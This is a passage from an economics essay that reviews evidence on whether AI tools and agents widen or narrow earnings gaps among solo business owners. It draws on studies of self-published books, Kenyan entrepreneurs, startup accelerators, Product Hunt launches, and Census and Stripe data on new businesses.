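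Their main worry, though, is that AI agents will cut the income of people who write open-source software. The software is free, and its authors often make money from people who visit the project's website and buy something extra. When an AI agent picks and uses the software, nobody visits. Tailwind, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, has more users than ever, but its creator says that traffic to its documentation is down about 40% from early 2023 and revenue is down close to 80%. In the example above, halving what each user is worth to a project's author would halve the number of released projects. A solo business owner whose customers arrive by reading free material has the same problem.

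### Does demand grow, and do niches compete?

Catovic acknowledges that new products can create demand as well as divide it. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, shows how much this might matter, because it raised the cost of making apps instead of lowering it. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store to estimate that the law would cut total app usage by about a third in the long run. If apps only divided a fixed amount of attention, total usage should stay the same.

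*Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that entry of new apps fell by 47% and the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. An app that did launch therefore had about the same chance of success as before. If this also works in the other direction, doubling launches would come close to doubling successes. I expect a somewhat smaller gain, because the people cheap tools draw in may be less able than those a costly law drove out.

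Even so, each app gets fewer downloads and less use when there are more apps around it. Ershov (2024) showed this in *Variety-Based Congestion in Online Markets*, using Google's early 2014 redesign of part of its Android store, which made games easier to find. According to the American Economic Association's summary, crowding cancelled nearly half of what consumers gained from the wider choice. An earlier draft, *The Effects of Consumer Search Costs on Entry and Quality* (Ershov, 2018), found that the number of new games rose by 33% compared with other apps after the redesign, and that most of the extra games were niche products.

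Niches can protect owners from this crowding if customers don't see products in other niches as substitutes. Competition regulators test for this by asking whether a single company that owned every product in a category could make them all slightly more costly to use without losing too many customers to other categories. *Merger Analysis in the App Economy* applies the test to Japanese app data from 2015 to 2017. Many categories of game pass it, so they are separate markets, but few other categories do. This suggests that a slightly different to-do list is unlikely to have a market to itself.

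Where niches are separate, cheaper entry opens up some that used to be too small. If customers in a niche spend $15,000 a year, it isn't worth entering for $50,000. If entry costs $10,000, one builder can enter and make $5,000 more than that. A second builder would leave them with $7,500 each, which is less than the entry cost, so nobody else has a reason to enter. Profits therefore don't fall to zero in a market with room for only one or two sellers.

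### What happened to books

Books are the best test so far because AI can write a whole book and listing it on Amazon costs almost nothing. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026).

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026 and matched the novels to daily sales. The number of books selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. These numbers exaggerate the fall because the sample has no books from before 2023. Its first quarter contains only new releases, while later quarters include a growing number of older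 books that have probably passed their peak sales.

A fairer comparison counts only each book's pre-orders and first 90 days of sales. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no detectable AI text it fell in seven of eight, so the fall isn't just the result of adding poor-selling AI books to the average. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where books without detectable AI text earned 35% more and where AI had arrived latest and was least common. Genres differ in many other ways, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their results as associations. Still, the pattern is what Catovic's model predicts.

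Books with a lot of AI text made up 20% of the titles and earned 11% of the revenue. A few did very well, and the most successful author name among them brought in $1.7 million from eight books, before Amazon's cut.

Reimers and Waldfogel explain how the number of good books can rise even when average quality falls. If 2,000 books come out instead of 1,000 and the mix of quality is the same, the 200th-best is now as good as the 100th-best used to be. The mix got worse after 2022, but the number of books rose enough that those ranked below the top 100 in their category each month were better than their predecessors. The top 100 did not improve. In the revised version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they report that the influx of new books raised the number of modestly used ones. That is good for participation, though a modestly used book rarely earns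 enough to cover its author's rent.

Readers' total benefit rose only about 10% when the number of book releases tripled, according to the NBER summary. The estimate in the first version of the paper was 53%. So demand responds only weakly to supply in this market.

Authors who published their first book in the AI era produced a disproportionate share of the poor books, whereas Catovic's model assumes that newcomers are as good as everyone else on average. This suggests another way for cheap entry to increase inequality. Adding many weak products to a market widens the spread of quality, which raises s and with it the top share.

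### How many owners could earn a living?

After these tests, it still seems right that cheaper entry brings in more sellers and lowers the typical seller's revenue. Catovic's suggestion that the number of real winners may stay small is less certain. The paper doesn't calculate how many owners would earn a living, though its equations make that possible.

Suppose customers in a market spend $1 billion a year, and ignore the outside option. An owner needs $50,000 in revenue to cover $10,000 in running costs and take home $40,000, the amount that counted as a living in the earlier example. The table compares a very unequal market, where the spread is 2.85 as in the App Store, with a more equal one, where the spread is 1.

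| | Entry cost $50,000 | Entry cost $5,000 | Entry cost $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Mean revenue | $50,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| **Spread of 2.85** (top 1% take 70%) | | | |
| Median revenue | $860 | $86 | $9 |
| Owners earning a living | 1,500 | 2,600 | 2,400 |
| **Spread of 1** (top 1% take 9%) | | | |
| Median revenue | $30,000 | $3,000 | $300 |
| Owners earning a living | 6,200 | 500 | 0 |

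In the unequal market, cutting the entry cost from $50,000 to $5,000 raises the number of owners who earn a living by about two-thirds, even though customers spend no more. There are ten times as many products and each takes in a tenth as much, but the biggest earners had far more than they needed. A product that would have made $600,000 now makes $60,000, which is still a living. At an entry cost of $500, the number of owners who earn a living has started to fall, because the money is spread too thinly even for many of the best products.

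In the more equal market, by contrast, most successful owners were earning only a little more than they needed, so dividing their revenue by ten leaves nearly all of them with less than they need. Capacity-limited services might look like this if agents made them easy to enter, although the limit on each provider's hours would leave some customers for everyone.

Of the 1,500 people who earn a living in the unequal market, only about 250 would still do so once the entry cost had fallen to $5,000. Roughly 2,300 of the 2,600 people then earning a living would be newcomers. Real owners with a reputation and loyal customers would probably fare better, as established authors have. Those authors have released more books since AI arrived, and they still write much of the better work.

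## Does AI help weaker business owners catch up, or strong ones pull ahead?

In Catovic's equations, the top share depends partly on how much products differ in quality. The calculations so far held that difference fixed, but AI could change it. The top share falls if AI helps the weakest owners most, because products become more alike, and rises if AI helps the strongest most. Researchers have found both patterns. Weaker workers usually gain most when AI helps with a single task, but the results for whole businesses look quite different.

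### Help with a single task

The best-known evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's study of 5,179 customer support workers during the introduction of a chat assistant that followed each conversation and suggested replies. Workers resolved about 14% more issues an hour on average, and the less skilled or less experienced resolved about 34% more, according to *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* (2024). The assistant did not significantly help the best workers, and weaker workers began to write more like the best ones, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of the research.

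If a novice used to resolve two issues an hour and an expert three, a 34% gain takes the novice to nearly 2.7 and closes about two-thirds of the gap. The assistant seems to have passed on what good workers already knew, and its users retained some of it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that during outages, people who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than before they started using it.

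Writing and programming show a similar pattern. *When the Scaffold Stays On* lists experiments in which ChatGPT narrowed the gap between workers on professional writing tasks and an AI coding assistant at large firms helped the less experienced developers most. But consultants who used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer on a task beyond its abilities. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment on Alibaba's customer service, found signs that AI disrupted the work of top performers. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from AI holding back the best workers.

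Sellers have gained from AI too, though it is harder to tell which ones gained most. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in online retail where the gains often looked larger for small and new sellers, but most of the differences were too uncertain to count as evidence.

### Why a business is harder

A support worker deals with whichever customer comes next, and the AI assistant suggests an answer to that customer's problem. A business owner has to decide which problem to work on, what to ask the AI, and which of its answers to act on. If the owner chooses badly, customers may not buy anything, and they won't necessarily say why.

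Speeding up one task may also do little for the business as a whole. Suppose an owner needs four weeks to write a new feature and two weeks to find out whether customers want it. An agent that writes code ten times as fast cuts the total from six weeks to 2.4, so the owner finishes 2.5 times as fast. More than 80% of that time is then spent finding out whether customers want the feature.

### Advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

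In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested AI's effect on whole businesses. They used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Most made monthly profits of between about $15 and $340.

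The researchers randomly gave half of the owners an adviser built on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other half received a standard business training guide, which almost nobody used. The researchers surveyed all the owners about revenue and profit three times before the experiment and four times in the two months after it began.

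On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference. But owners who had been in the top half before the experiment did about 15% better than similar owners without the adviser, while those in the bottom half did about 8% worse. The evidence is stronger for the loss (p = 0.007) than for the gain (p = 0.07), which could be due to chance. The gap between the two groups probably isn't due to chance (p = 0.013), and the researchers had planned in advance to test for it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and is a little more cautious about the gain, saying that strong owners "may have benefited by over 15%".

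In the February 2024 draft, the researchers thought that weak owners had done worse because they asked the AI about harder tasks. They later found that weak and strong owners asked much the same things and got much the same advice. When they trained a program to guess from an owner's messages whether the owner was weak or strong, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Weak and strong owners differed in which advice they acted on. The average owner with access to the adviser received nearly two dozen suggestions. Weak owners tended to choose generic ones. When describing recent changes to their business, 51% of weak owners with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 39% of those without it. Strong owners were more likely to make changes that suited their own business. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming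 accessories in an internet café. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the results for revenue and profit.

If the estimates are right, a strong owner who used to earn five times as much as a weak one now earns about 6.25 times as much. In a market where incomes are log-normal with a spread of 1, adding 15% to every income in the top half and taking 8% from every income in the bottom half cuts the bottom half's share from 16% to 13%, but raises the top 1%'s share only from 9.2% to 9.5%. The top 1%'s share barely rises because most of the other income also went to strong owners, who gained the same 15%.

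The result may not carry over fully to richer countries. HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* points out that AI models have seen less data about emerging markets and that firms there can absorb fewer mistakes. The experiment also tested only advice, so the owner still had to do the work.

### Startups that learned where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a newer experiment with 515 startups in an accelerator, a short programme that helps young companies grow. Every startup received AI credits and technical training. According to Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, this package was worth about $25,000, and the groups differed only in the content of a weekly 60-minute workshop. In it, 255 startups studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the other 260 learned about ordinary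 entrepreneurship.

Over about ten weeks, the first group found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers and made 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for staff didn't change. One startup went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue without hiring any technical staff, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

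Revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. This differs from the Kenyan result because a startup at the 90th percentile is one that out-earned 90% of its group at the end of the programme, and it may not have been ahead at the beginning. Passages from the paper quoted in thinkingaides' *The Mapping Problem* suggest that startups with more customers or revenue at the outset didn't generally gain more, and the blog says the same of those with technical founders. Startups without a paying customer were the most likely to gain from the workshops by winning one.

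In the startup experiment, AI therefore seems to have stretched the top of the distribution without favouring firms that were already strong. That makes incomes less equal in any given year but leaves the top places open to newcomers. It also means that a few hours of teaching can matter a great deal, in which case the advantage should shrink as rivals learn the same ideas.

These were ambitious startups that had won places in a selective programme, and some of the data was self-reported. A solo owner with a part-time shop may respond differently.

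### What AI can build, and who benefits

Both experiments recruited people who already had a business. Cao and Bhatia (2026), in *Vibecoding and Digital Entrepreneurship*, studied 45,226 new ventures that launched between 2021 and 2024 on Product Hunt, a website where people announce new digital products.

Cao and Bhatia sorted the products into 310 groups by their descriptions. They then had Anthropic's model Claude rate a sample from each group from 0 to 4, according to how much of the product someone could build by vibe coding. In some groups AI could do essentially all the work. In others it could do part of it, but people still had to handle something difficult, such as security, hardware or specialist knowledge. Cao and Bhatia compared both kinds with groups in which AI could do little, using difference-in-differences to see what changed after October 2022, when AI coding tools began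 to spread.

| Change after October 2022, compared with products AI could do little to build | AI can build everything | AI can build part of it |
|---|---|---|
| First-time launches | +15% | +19% |
| Launches that still had website visitors a year later | +5% (not distinguishable from zero) | +11% |

More people took part in both cases, but the number of lasting ventures clearly rose only where AI did part of the work. Cao and Bhatia suggest that when AI can build the whole product, customers and competitors can build their own substitutes. Gawer made a similar point to The Economist about products that are cheap to copy.

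All of the 11% rise came from ventures with at least one founder who had a degree or recent job in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The effect was close to zero for ventures without such a founder. Among ventures that AI could partly build and that had already launched before AI tools spread, those with mostly engineers on staff more than doubled their website traffic relative to the others.

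That runs against the expectation that vibe coding helps non-programmers most. But in China, the extra firms that appeared after ChatGPT came entirely from small and first-time entrepreneurs, according to *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025). *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) reports that the first version of Cao and Bhatia's paper, *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found an especially strong effect on entry among founders without managerial experience. The two versions needn't conflict, because inexperience in management is different from inexperience in engineering. Founders may also need more than one kind of skill between them, and *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) reports that the best outcomes still go mostly to teams.

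A year of website visits is a low bar, and it does not measure income. The difference between 5% and 11% is also fairly small. The result for engineers is more convincing because, in products that AI could partly build, the difference between founders with and without a technical background was large and statistically clear.

### The steps left to people

Cao and Bhatia explain their result with the O-ring argument from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. In Kremer's model, making something takes a chain of steps, and if one fails the whole product fails, as when a faulty rubber O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who applied this to automation. He argued that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

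Suppose a product's value is how well it is built multiplied by how well it is sold. Four owners have different skills, and then AI agents let anyone build at a quality of 0.9.

| Owner | Building | Selling | Value before | Value with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Good at building | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Good at selling | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
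| Good at neither | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Agents make selling well more valuable. For an owner who builds badly, selling well now adds 0.54 to the product's value, up from 0.18. But the group has become more equal, and the share of the total that goes to the owner who is good at both building and selling has fallen from 56% to 38%. So the O-ring argument explains which skills gain value, but it doesn't by itself predict that income will become more concentrated. It does predict this if the skill that agents replace was common and the skill they leave to people is rare, or if skilled people get more out of agents than others do.

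The second of these probably happened on Product Hunt. The tools of 2022 to 2024 could write routine code but were poor at designing systems and keeping them secure. Engineers had the advantage because they could do that remaining work and were better at checking the code. If agents do those steps too, the advantage should move towards people who know a trade, have an audience or can sell.

### Does the AI help with the work or do it?

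Ide and Talamàs (2023) propose a theory of why some studies find that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers while others find that it widens it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, they distinguish AI that can only assist people from autonomous AI, which can also do the work itself.

In their model, each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1 and faces problems of varying difficulty. Someone with knowledge of 0.4 can solve 40% of them, and so produces 0.4 when working alone. People can also form firms, in which the less knowledgeable do the routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to someone who knows more. Helping takes up the expert's time, which is scarce in the model, while computing power is plentiful.

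Take Ide and Talamàs's example in which each request for help uses up half of a unit of the expert's time, and suppose that AI agents have knowledge of 0.425. An agent gets stuck on 57.5% of its problems, so one person can supervise 1 / (0.5 × 0.575), or about 3.5 agents. If that person can solve everything, each agent produces 1. Each costs 0.425 to rent, because that is what it could produce without help. The person keeps 0.575 from each of the 3.5 agents, which comes to 2. In general, someone with knowledge z who supervises agents with knowledge a earns

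$$w(z) = \frac{z-a}{h\,(1-a)}$$

where h is the time each request takes. The table solves the model for three people, with knowledge spread evenly across the population. An assistant here is an AI that can answer questions but can't do the work.

| Earnings | Before AI | Assistant, knowledge 0.425 | Agent, knowledge 0.425 | Assistant, knowledge 0.85 | Agent, knowledge 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
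| Person with knowledge 0 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Person with knowledge 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.13 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Person with knowledge 1 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Top earnings divided by bottom | 4.4 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

Assistants narrow the gap because they give the least knowledgeable people cheap expertise without competing for their work. Agents with little knowledge widen the gap because they compete with those people, and because the best experts switch from helping them to supervising agents. Agents with a lot of knowledge also help the least knowledgeable people, who can take their problems to an agent. Total output is always higher with agents than with assistants.

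The person with knowledge of 0.75 gains while the agents know less than that person does, then loses the whole gain once the agents know more. In this example, better agents leave roughly the bottom 60% and the top 5% of people better off than before AI, while the skilled people in between lose.

Ide and Talamàs point out that the experiments that found levelling, including the customer support study, all tested assistants. They also cite a study of job advertisements, which found that openings for entry-level office work fell after ChatGPT's release while those for executives rose. Their model predicts this pattern for agents that know relatively little.

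The Kenyan result fits the model less well. The WhatsApp adviser was an assistant, so the weak owners should have gained the most, but they lost money. In the model, asking for help can't make anyone worse at their job. In practice, advice can be wrong for a particular business, and an owner who can't tell will pay for the discount or advertisement anyway.

The model also understates what the very best can earn, because it limits how many agents one person can supervise. Nobody in the table earns more than 2. That limit suits a service such as consulting, where the consultant checks all the work that agents produce. For the owner of a scalable product, the same lead in knowledge could bring a far larger lead in income.

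### What more capable agents might change

Most of these results come from older AI tools. The Kenyan owners got advice from GPT-4, and the last launches in Cao and Bhatia's data were in December 2024. Both came before the sharp rise in agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index. Cao and Bhatia warn that more autonomous AI could erode the advantage of ventures built on complex software.

Better agents could help weak owners with the problem they had in Kenya. The adviser there had only the information that owners typed into WhatsApp. An agent with access to a shop's sales and costs could calculate that a discount would lose money, or test it on a few products first. If the agent chooses well, the owner's judgement matters less, and weaker owners should catch up in how well they run their businesses.

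Weaker owners may still not catch up in income, because their competitors will have the same agents. AI will be able to build more products entirely, and launches of such products rose on Product Hunt without a clear rise in lasting ventures. An owner's income will then depend more on what agents can't supply to everyone, such as existing customers' trust, exclusive data or a licence to practise. Some people who have these things are poor programmers, and they have the most to gain from better agents. A nurse who understands how a clinic schedules its shifts could now build software that a programmer without that knowledge would have got wrong.

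So far, though, none of the studies that measured whole businesses' results has found clear evidence that weaker owners gained more. Strong owners pulled ahead in Kenya, the best results improved most among the startups, and technical founders accounted for the lasting new ventures on Product Hunt. It therefore seems safer to expect the spread of earnings to stay about the same or widen somewhat over the next few years than to expect agents to narrow it. The most useful test of this would be to repeat the Kenyan experiment with an agent that sees the accounts and carries out the changes, because that would separate the owners' poor judgement from everything else that holds weak businesses back.

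## Who has started solo businesses since AI tools arrived, and what have they earned?

Official records of new businesses cover far more people than the experiments in Kenya and at the startup accelerator, but they are weaker evidence about causes. They show a clear rise in the number of people starting businesses with no plans to hire. Earnings are harder to track, and most of the recent figures come from one payments company, Stripe.

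### Applications without plans to hire

Americans who start a business often apply to the tax authority for an Employer Identification Number. Owners with no employees use one too, for example to open a business bank account. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) reports 534,947 applications for September 2026, adjusted for the time of year. The Bureau expects 29,022 of them, about one in eighteen, to lead to a business that pays wages within a year.

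The Bureau doesn't publish a count of likely nonemployer businesses, but it does flag "high-propensity" applications, the ones most likely to lead to a payroll. It flags applications that come from a corporation, mention hiring, give a date for the first wages, or belong to an industry where new businesses often hire, such as restaurants. Researchers treat the rest as likely solo businesses. Michael Normyle, who studied the applications for the stock exchange Nasdaq, told Interactive Brokers that he uses "solo" in this sense.

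The rest is growing faster than the flagged group. The table compares the U.S. Census Bureau's (2026) figures for February with those in its *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026).

| Applications | February 2026 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-propensity (likely employers) | 145,918 | 149,714 | +2.6% |
| All others (likely solo) | 350,525 | 381,709 | +8.9% |
| Total | 496,443 | 531,423 | +7.0% |

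The rise is recent. *Business Applications*, a series from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 5.41 million applications in 2021, 5.08 million in 2022, 5.48 million in 2023 and 5.21 million in 2024. Applications therefore did not grow steadily in the first two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They reached 5.62 million in 2025, and the total for June 2026 was about 16% above FRED's total for June 2025. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), from Stripe's economics newsletter, dates the acceleration to late 2024.

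According to Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom*, applications from likely solo businesses have risen more than 20% since early 2025, while those from likely employers have stayed about flat. Axios adds that some of the increase seems to come from tax changes that pushed people who sell on sites such as Etsy and eBay to register. Many of them were probably selling already, so their applications don't represent new businesses.

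A change in how the Bureau sorts applications makes this caveat more serious. In late 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau (2025) announced that it would remove applications for internet sales from the high-propensity group, and it revised earlier years to match. Most online sellers now fall into the remaining group, which researchers call solo.

Other solo businesses are wrongly counted as likely employers, because an application to form a corporation is flagged as high-propensity even if the founder never intends to hire. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports a Bank of America Institute finding that high-propensity applications rose 15.1% in the year to January 2026, while applications with explicit hiring plans fell 4.4%. This is weak evidence because it compares single months, and it doesn't fit well with Nasdaq's flat trend. But you would expect this pattern if more founders were incorporating and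 planning not to hire.

Fraud is another possible explanation. In 2020 the US government offered small businesses pandemic loans that required little more than an Employer Identification Number, and many people applied for a number without planning to run a real business. Tedeschi and his co-authors point out that no comparable scheme exists now. US fraud also can't explain the growth they report in other countries. Since 2017, business registrations have risen by roughly 40% in Australia, 70% in Finland and 80% in France, and these rises sped up in 2025.

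### How much of the rise comes from AI?

*AI and the American Workforce* (Palagashvili 2026), written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, compares sectors that use AI heavily with sectors that don't. Applications for businesses likely to be solo rose 26.8% in professional services, information, education and finance between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026. In construction and wholesale trade they fell 0.4%. Applications in the two groups had moved together until the end of 2023.

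Retail, where most people selling goods on Etsy and eBay would register, is in neither group, so the tax changes probably don't explain much of this gap. However, the comparison group has only two sectors, which makes it weak, and one of them, construction, has problems of its own. Palagashvili calls the results descriptive. The four exposed sectors also make up just under a quarter of all applications, so their 26.8% rise accounts for only part of the national increase.

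In a household survey, the number of self-employed people without employees rose 20% from 2022–23 to 2025 in the ten occupations most exposed to AI and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Among management analysts, a group that includes many consultants, the share working this way rose from 5.6% to 7.0%. The survey can't show whether people set up alone because AI makes it possible or because firms have stopped hiring.

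*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) has a more careful design. It estimates how much of each industry's work people do with AI, based on the share of Claude conversations that concern each of about 19,000 work tasks. It then uses difference-in-differences to compare new firms in industries above and below the median for AI use, before and after the AI tools of late 2022. Over half of the narrowly defined industries have no measurable AI use, so this is close to comparing industries where people use AI with industries where they don't.

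In a commercial database of US firms covering 2020 to 2024, the number of new firms rose about 20% more in industries exposed to AI than in unexposed ones. The same comparison using Census Bureau data on business applications gives only 3.8%. The Census data group industries into about twenty broad sectors that mix exposed and unexposed industries, which should shrink the estimate, but the gap is large and the two figures are best quoted together.

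Founders' own accounts point to the lower end. *2026 New Business Formation* (Terrazas, 2026) reports on a survey by Gusto, a payroll company, of 1,051 people who started businesses in 2025. 60% had used AI to help launch, but only 3% thought they probably wouldn't have started without it. If the founders are right, AI added about 3% to the number of new businesses in the survey. But people aren't good at judging what they would have done otherwise, and a founder who believes they would have started anyway might have given up halfway.

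*AI as "Co-founder"*, the study of China mentioned earlier, falls between the other findings. It divides the country into cells of about five square kilometres and compares those where someone filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with other cells in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms a quarter than the others. That adds up to roughly 51,000 extra firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in China. Cells with many patents in other fields showed no comparable rise, so knowledge of AI seems to have mattered rather than general inventiveness.

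The extra Chinese firms count as small because they have less than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) in registered capital, but they aren't necessarily solo businesses. New firms also had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams, and registrations of larger firms fell.

The estimates for China and those by Bena and colleagues use data that end in 2024 or early 2025, before most of the recent surge in applications and before agents could complete much work alone. They also compare more exposed places or industries with less exposed ones. If AI has made it easier to start a business everywhere, these comparisons leave out that part of the effect, and the estimates are too low.

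### Who the new founders are

OpenAI's case for wide participation depends on new kinds of people starting businesses, and there is some sign that this is happening. Bena and colleagues find that new firms in exposed industries appeared in more states and counties than before. The increase was larger outside California, Massachusetts and New York, where most venture capital is, and in counties with few workers experienced in the industry. Concentration across counties fell about 16% more in exposed industries than in others.

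In China the gains were in neighbourhoods that already had AI expertise, which seems to point towards concentration. But they weren't confined to the main technology centres, since the result holds when Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong are excluded. The share of founders who had started another firm in the previous three years also fell in the neighbourhoods with AI expertise.

The American founders increasingly come from occupations where people use AI a lot, such as programming. In exposed industries, mentions of AI and machine-learning skills in their LinkedIn profiles roughly doubled after 2022, while mentions of raising capital and making deals declined. Their former employers were mostly growing, and they don't appear to have taken a pay cut to start their firms, which suggests that they were pursuing an opportunity rather than responding to a job loss. However, Bena and colleagues could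 match founders for only about a third of the startups, and the startups come from Crunchbase, a database investors use to look for companies, which wouldn't include a laid-off copywriter who now freelances.

The average startup in the Crunchbase sample had 4.6 employees at the end of its first year, and exposure to AI cut this by nearly a quarter. Startups with a single employee became much more common in exposed categories but not in the others. Employment at firms less than two years old still rose 7.4% more in exposed industries, because there were so many more firms, and average pay at these firms rose about 5% more. Up to 2024, the new companies together were therefore paying out more in wages, although it is reasonable to fear, as sceptics do, that the founder of any one company will keep the money that staff would have earned.

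### Revenue at the middle and at the top

Stripe Atlas is a service that sets up companies for founders and connects them to Stripe's payment system. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that the median solo-founded startup on Atlas in 2025 made 23% less revenue in its first six months than the median one in 2024. Revenue for the best-earning tenth rose 19%. That group made 61 times as much as the median, up from about 34 times four years earlier.

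The two annual changes imply that the ratio was about 39 in 2024, so roughly four-fifths of the four-year increase came in a single year. That timing fits the arrival of much better coding tools, but it also means the trend depends heavily on one group of founders, whose first six months may not be typical.

In Catovic's model of crowded markets, adding more builders of the same kind lowers everyone's revenue in proportion, so this ratio stays the same. It rises only if the log-normal spread, s, gets wider. If revenue roughly follows a log-normal distribution, we can calculate how much wider. The table gives two answers, one for the firm at the 90th percentile and one for the average firm in the top tenth, because "top decile" can mean either.

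| Meaning of "top decile" | Spread, four years earlier | Spread, 2025 | Implied share of the top 1%, four years earlier | Implied share of the top 1%, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm at the 90th percentile | 2.75 | 3.21 | 66% | 81% |
| Average of the top tenth | 1.78 | 2.03 | 29% | 38% |

On either reading, the spread widened by about 15%, and the top 1% of firms' share of all revenue rose by 9 to 15 percentage points. Stripe hasn't published that share, so it is estimated by assuming a log-normal distribution. That assumption may not hold at the very top, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures.

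None of this shows that any particular founder did worse. As AI makes it easier to start a company, more people may incorporate before they have a customer, or to test an idea for a weekend. Revenues are so spread out that a few such newcomers can lower the median a lot. With the spread implied for 2024, adding 7% to 11% more founders who earn almost nothing would cut the median by 23%, even if every other founder's revenue stayed the same. Across the United States, applications for businesses likely to be solo grew faster than that.

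Newcomers at the bottom can't explain the rise at the top, though. They make the group larger, so its top tenth includes some firms that used to fall just below it. In the same calculation, this alone would have lowered the top-decile figure by about a tenth. The figure instead rose by 19%, so the most successful solo founders of 2025 earned considerably more than those of 2024.

Carey's figures count anyone without a cofounder as a "solo founder", including people who have employees, so some of these businesses may not be solo. The figures also cover only Stripe customers, and Atlas attracts people who want to build startups, not plumbers or translators. Atlas founders who register a corporation would count as likely employers in the Census data. The boom in solo applications and the widening gap on Atlas therefore mostly involve different people.

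Stripe also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells services to founders and Carey's post ends with an advertisement for Atlas. There is reason for caution about the success stories, but the falling median is easier to believe, because a company that wants more people to found startups has little reason to invent it.

### What the successful solo founders sell

Carey ranks solo founders of startups incorporated in 2022 and 2023 by their first two years of revenue, and compares the top decile with the middle decile. The top group was about twice as likely to sell AI-native products, whose main function depends on an AI model. After two years, AI-native startups had made almost twice as much revenue as the other solo-founded startups.

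Stripe expected a few enormous successes to explain this result, but revenue at the 99th percentile was nearly the same for both kinds of startup, and the AI-native ones were ahead from about the 50th percentile to the 95th. This is the best evidence in the Stripe data that AI can spread revenue more widely, because it helped many fairly successful founders and not just the top few. Founders in the bottom half did not benefit in this way.

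But "AI-native" describes what a company sells, not how much its owner relies on agents. A founder who uses agents for every job but sells a plain invoicing tool wouldn't count, while a founder who sells an AI product might do everything else by hand. The comparison therefore measures the value of selling AI during a boom in demand at least as much as the value of running a company with it. The advantage should shrink as more people sell similar products. AI-native firms also have to pay for the models in their products, so their lead in take-home income is probably smaller than their lead in revenue.

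In their first month, the top founders sold in ten countries on average, compared with three for the median founder, and sales abroad made up 51% of their revenue, compared with 2%. Some of the difference comes from where they live, because top founders were slightly more likely to be outside the United States and to sell into it early. The pattern still fits Rosen's theory that the best sellers of scalable products earn more mainly by serving a larger market. But Carey identified the top founders afterwards, so their products may also have reached more countries because they were selling well.

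The typical founder's earnings depend even more on whether they sell to businesses or consumers. After two years, the median solo founder selling to businesses made more than four times as much as the median one selling to consumers. In the top decile, the advantage was less than twofold. The ratio of top-decile to median earnings was therefore more than twice as high among founders selling to consumers. This is roughly what theories of reinforcement and niches would predict, since consumer products depend more on rankings and popularity, while business customers often have particular needs that a small supplier can meet.

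Top-decile startups also kept more of their customers. Nearly 30% came back the following month, compared with 8% in the middle decile. An agent can build the product and write the advertisement, but a founder who loses 92% of new customers within a month has to keep finding replacements.

### More solo businesses above $1 million

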